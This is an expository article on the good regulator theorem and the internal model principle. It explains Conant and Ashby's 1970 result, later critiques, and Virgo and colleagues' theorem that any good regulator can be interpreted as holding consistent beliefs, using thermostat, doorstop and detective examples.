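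The other peculiarity is that the beliefs never overlap. Since μ sends each hidden state to one state of the controller, each hidden state belongs to only one belief. Ordinary beliefs can overlap. If someone doesn't know which of two cups hides a coin, they consider both possible. After they look under one cup, they consider only one possible, so their later belief is part of their earlier one.

The three-state machine that Virgo and colleagues described in 2021 behaves like that person, passing from uncertainty to certainty. In possibilistic terms, its beliefs are {a, b}, {a} and {b}, which overlap. This interpretation is consistent, but it cannot come from a model in the control-theory sense. So although every such model yields a filtering interpretation, many filtering interpretations do not come from one.

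Baltieri and colleagues conclude that filtering interpretations give the more general account of what it means for one system to model another, and that the control-theory definition is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. Their account also makes sense of Wonham's 1976 remark that the environment in the principle is a "convenient fiction" for specifying what the controller has to do. The environment is the hidden part of an interpretation. It may describe something physical, but it only needs to satisfy the consistency equation.

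### Is the definition too generous already?

Some critics think that the control-theory definition already admits too much, and a more general notion admits even more. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock, but radioactive decay inside it serves as a clock. The rock's position and the time together determine whether the present wave is high or low. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups so that the rock alternates between them in step with the waves.

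The rock then meets even Wonham's stricter criteria for containing a model. By the theorem of Baltieri and colleagues, an observer can also attribute to it a correct belief about every wave. Thobani argues that a person could not use the rock to predict the waves without some independent way to recognise the two groups, because they would have to know the wave already to say which group the rock is in.

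Thobani argues that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. The theorem cannot establish this, because it covers only how the controller's states change, not its outputs. Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent comes closer, since it requires each output to be the best action given the attributed belief. Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of a stance that an observer may take, so they would not accept that it has to belong to the system alone. On their view, the rock example shows that some available stances are worthless, and the observer needs some further reason to prefer a better one.

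In August 2025 Virgo and colleagues said the March paper's result shows that "being a model" implies "having a model". Here, a system is a model of something if it behaves like a coarse copy of it, and has a model if its states encode beliefs about it. The group saw the result's main limitation as its requirement that the controller can observe the plant completely, in addition to the internal model principle's other assumptions. An agent with a body and a few sensors can rarely observe everything about what it is trying to control.

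## Why every good regulator can be said to have a model

In August 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does not require the internal model principle's assumptions. It covers any agent that can stay within acceptable limits, however little it senses. Their paper's title alludes to Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which people often cite in support of claims its proof does not establish.

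### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds with an action, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the action. At an airport, for instance, the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and the control tower is the regulator. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

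In any given state of the system, all the actions that a successful regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by taking the action with the more common outcome a little more often, but that entropy is already as low as possible. The regulator would therefore do just as well with only one of these actions for each state. Its action would then be a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model of the system.

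This does not cover "every good regulator". A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good actions is just as successful, even though its action isn't a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex, but their title omits the exception. Virgo and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing the gap, Baez in a 2016 blog post and Wentworth in his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, Baez got stuck on Conant and Ashby's notation and unclear hypotheses, and published a guess at their theorem's essential core instead.

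Wentworth also found the notion of a model too weak. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's exact state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that merely copied this state to its output would count as a model, and so would one that ignored the state. Thobani imagines ground that always slopes so that a golf ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and it counts as a model because its angle is a constant function of the hole's position.

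A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. If streets tend to fill with garbage and nobody can reliably keep them clean, a regulator may achieve the lowest entropy by letting them fill up. Another reader in the same comments replied that Conant and Ashby chose this criterion openly and never claimed it matched what people want.

Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep the organism alive, and that anyone designing a complex regulator can safely begin by building a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, still accepts their claim that regulation requires an internal model, and denies only that having one makes a thermostat conscious.

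Artificial Life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and simple machines, has produced many apparent counterexamples. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles that steer towards a lamp because each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that uses a small network of artificial neurons to catch some falling objects and avoid others. Neither the vehicles nor the agent seem to contain anything like a map of their surroundings.

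### Regulation as staying inside a set

Virgo and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. An agent in state x takes the action ω(x). The environment, in state y, responds to an action a with a new state y′ and a sensor reading s:

g(y, a) = (y′, s).

The agent then moves to its next state, u(x, s). Nothing here is random, so each pair (x, y) determines the next pair.

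An observer decides what counts as success by choosing a good set G of pairs. For a thermostat, G contains every pair in which the room's temperature is acceptable. Being in G now is not enough, since some good pairs lead to bad ones. A regulating set R is therefore a set of pairs that meets three conditions:

1. It has at least one member.
2. It is forward-closed, meaning that every pair in R leads to another pair in R (or back to itself).
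3. It lies inside G.

The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. If the agent and its environment start in R, they never leave it, and so they never leave G.

In a simple example, a room's temperature can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 1 and 2 are good. The thermostat has three states: idle, heat and cool. Their actions change the temperature by 0, +1 and −1 respectively, but never to below 0 or above 3. The sensor reports whether the new temperature is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). The thermostat always moves to heat after a low reading and to cool after a high one.

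| Thermostat and temperature | Action | New temperature | Reading | Next thermostat state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle, 1 | 0 | 1 | low | heat |
| idle, 2 | 0 | 2 | high | cool |
| heat, 1 | +1 | 2 | high | cool |
| cool, 2 | −1 | 1 | low | heat |

The four pairs in the left-hand column form a regulating set. G also contains heat at temperature 2 and cool at temperature 1, but these lead to temperatures 3 and 0, so no regulating set can include them.

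### Reading beliefs off the regulating set

The belief map assigns to each agent state the environment states that accompany it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

For the thermostat, ψ(idle) = {1, 2}, ψ(heat) = {1} and ψ(cool) = {2}.

These sets count as beliefs only if they change as beliefs should. Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows that the environment is in some set B, takes action a and receives reading s. The person can conclude that the new state is in

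update(B, a, s) = {y′ : g(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

They also let the person forget, which means adopting any larger set that includes this one. A belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and reading s,

update(ψ(x), ω(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)),

where ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. In the March 2025 paper the new belief had to equal the correct update. Here it may be vaguer than the evidence allows, as long as it doesn't exclude anything that the evidence leaves open.

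Suppose the thermostat starts in idle, with the belief {1, 2}. Its action doesn't change the temperature. A low reading rules out 2, and the thermostat moves to heat, whose belief is {1}. A high reading rules out 1, and it moves to cool, whose belief is {2}. The first reading is therefore informative, and the initial belief overlaps with both beliefs that can follow it. Interpretations from the internal model principle have neither feature.

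From then on, the attributed beliefs are certain and every reading is the expected one. But if the thermostat starts in heat when the temperature is 0, the observer attributes to it the false belief {1}, which implies that the next reading must be high. The temperature rises to 1 and the reading is low, which is subjectively impossible, so the updated set is empty and the condition allows any next belief. The thermostat stays in heat, and its belief {1} is now true.

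The beliefs also depend on which regulating set the observer picks. If the observer leaves out the pair (idle, 1), the other three pairs still form a regulating set. But ψ(idle) becomes {2}, so the same device counts as certain before it has read its sensor.

### The theorem and its proof

Virgo and colleagues treat goals in the same way as beliefs. The normative map

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

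gives the environment states in which the agent's attributed goal is satisfied while the agent is in state x. For the thermostat it is {1, 2} in every state. They call an agent a subjective good regulator if it has a consistent belief map, if ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, and if ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x. By its own attributed beliefs, such an agent always meets its goal.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps φ and ψ built from G and R. The observer's model of the environment is the environment itself. The proof matches the conditions one by one.

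A pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x). So R is non-empty exactly when at least one belief ψ(x) is non-empty, and R is a subset of G exactly when ψ(x) is a subset of φ(x) for every x.

The remaining step is to show that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. Suppose first that R is forward-closed, and take any y′ in update(ψ(x), ω(x), s). By the definition of the update, some y in ψ(x) leads to y′ and produces the reading s. The pair (x, y) is in R, so the next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is in R too. Hence y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), as consistency requires.

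Suppose instead that ψ is consistent, and take any pair (x, y) in R. Let y′ and s be the new environment state and the reading that follow. Since y is in ψ(x), y′ is in the update, and by consistency it is also in ψ(u(x, s)). The next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is therefore in R, so R is forward-closed.

The proof depends on the agent being allowed to forget information. Several pairs in R may lead to the same agent state, and the belief assigned to that state has to include the environment states from all of those pairs, even if a person could have told from the latest reading which state the environment was in.

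### Doorstops and detectives

An obvious objection is that the theorem only restates R in terms of belief. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the two maps as the sets R and G "in disguise". They also test the theorem on something nobody would say has a model.

A doorstop holds a door open by being there. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading, so R is in effect a set of environment states, and ψ maps the doorstop's only state to all of R. Under this interpretation, the doorstop reasons that the environment was in R and must still be there, because states in R lead only to states in R. R may be complicated, but the doorstop's belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial.

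A broken thermostat that always stays idle is also a good regulator, with ψ(idle) = {1, 2}, because the room's temperature in the example changes only when something heats or cools it. A person could infer from a low reading that the temperature was 1, but the attributed belief remains {1, 2}, which counts as forgetting. The working thermostat is more useful because it also brings the room back from 0 or 3, but the definition of a good regulator requires only some set of safe starting points.

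At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only the culprit is left. Suppose there are three suspects, and the good set requires her to have named the right one by the tenth day. If R includes a case for each suspect being guilty, and she always starts in the same state, her first belief contains all three. By the tenth day, R can pair the state in which she has accused the butler only with cases where the butler is guilty. So she has to narrow her beliefs, and she can do that correctly only by using what she finds out.

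The model attributed to a regulator still depends on R. A detective who always accuses the butler is also a good regulator if the observer includes in R only the cases in which the butler did it. The observer then treats the detective as certain from the start that the butler is guilty. The attributed model has to be informative only when the observer requires the regulator to succeed across a range of circumstances that call for different actions.

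Virgo and colleagues answer the objection by accepting that some models are more trivial than others, since a theorem about every good regulator has to cover doorstops too. They expect many systems, including those of Braitenberg and Beer, to fall between the doorstop, whose model is trivial, and the detective, whose model is not. They suggest that the model becomes less trivial as the agent and its environment become more "intertwined", with the task depending on feedback between them. They don't define a measure of this, so the theorem alone can't be used to tell how trivial a particular agent's model is. They also think the theorem doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model.

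### What the observer contributes

The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and, by choosing R, how it does it. The definition of regulation is symmetric between the two machines except for the order in which they act, so an observer could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat. If the observer is a robot's designer, G may be part of the robot's specification. Virgo and colleagues suggest that for a biologist, G may be a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

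The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses the boundary and the goal. An agent that could regulate some environment can always be interpreted as believing that it is in that environment, even if it is somewhere else. Virgo and colleagues mention several ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary and goal together, score the choices numerically, or base the goal on biology, perhaps by defining G as the set of states in which the system still exists.

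Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, applies the theorem in a speculative cosmology and concludes that certain structures are required to maintain internal models. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that someone observing these structures can interpret them as having models, and Zhuravlev doesn't specify a regulating set. The paper is a sign that people are starting to use the theorem, but it doesn't test it.

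### Regulating oneself

Organisms mostly regulate their own bodies. In that case G restricts only the agent's state x, and φ(x) contains every environment state if x is healthy and none if it isn't. The beliefs are still about the environment, because the environment affects the body's next state.

A lizard, for example, will overheat if it basks on a hot rock. The pair (basking, hot rock) may be in G, since the lizard is fine for now, but it can't be in R. The observer must therefore attribute to the basking lizard a belief that the rock isn't hot, although the lizard's goal concerns only its own temperature. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself has a model of its environment. They see a possible link with enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces meaning to an organism's need to maintain itself.

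### Noise and continuous time

The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues think extending it to allow several possible next states would be straightforward, but they do not find the extension to probabilities obvious. One difficulty is that forward-closure permits no exceptions. If each gust of wind has even a tiny chance of blowing a ship further off course than its target allows, no regulating set exists, however good the autopilot. If the gusts have a known maximum strength and the environment's state determines them, an autopilot that always keeps the ship within two degrees of its course qualifies, although the internal model principle excludes it.

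### Theorems that assume more

Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions. Wentworth repaired the 1970 theorem by assuming that an optimal regulator receives information in two stages and stores as little as possible between them. The second stage determines which of many tasks the regulator faces. If the tasks are varied enough, what it stores must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior over the system's state. This result concerns the regulator's memory and holds whatever stance an observer takes. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stays closer to the original by minimising entropy, but it allows the regulator imperfect knowledge.

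At Google DeepMind, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked how much an agent's choices reveal about its environment. Their agent can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They also assume that the agent sees the environment's whole state and doesn't act at random, and that every state is reachable from every other. Someone who knows only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

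√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075. The method is to offer the agent two goals, such as getting a certain result at most k times in a fixed number of attempts, or more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches goals gives an estimate of P.

This model describes the real environment, and nobody has to choose an interpretation. But the result applies only to agents competent at many goals, so it doesn't cover a thermostat. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They add that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability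 and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act at random and to environments that they observe only in part.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats the world and the regulator as two deterministic programs. A regulator is good if the shortest program that prints the world's output is shorter when the regulator is on than when it is off. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program allows a shorter description of the world's program.

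Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, and proves an upper limit on the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the output. This limit halves for each bit by which the information they share falls short of Δ. The conclusion is only probabilistic. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so applying the result means estimating Δ with compression software. The result also involves no beliefs that change with evidence. But it excludes the broken thermostat. An idle thermostat has the same effect on the room as one that is switched off, so Δ is zero and the device doesn't count as a good regulator.
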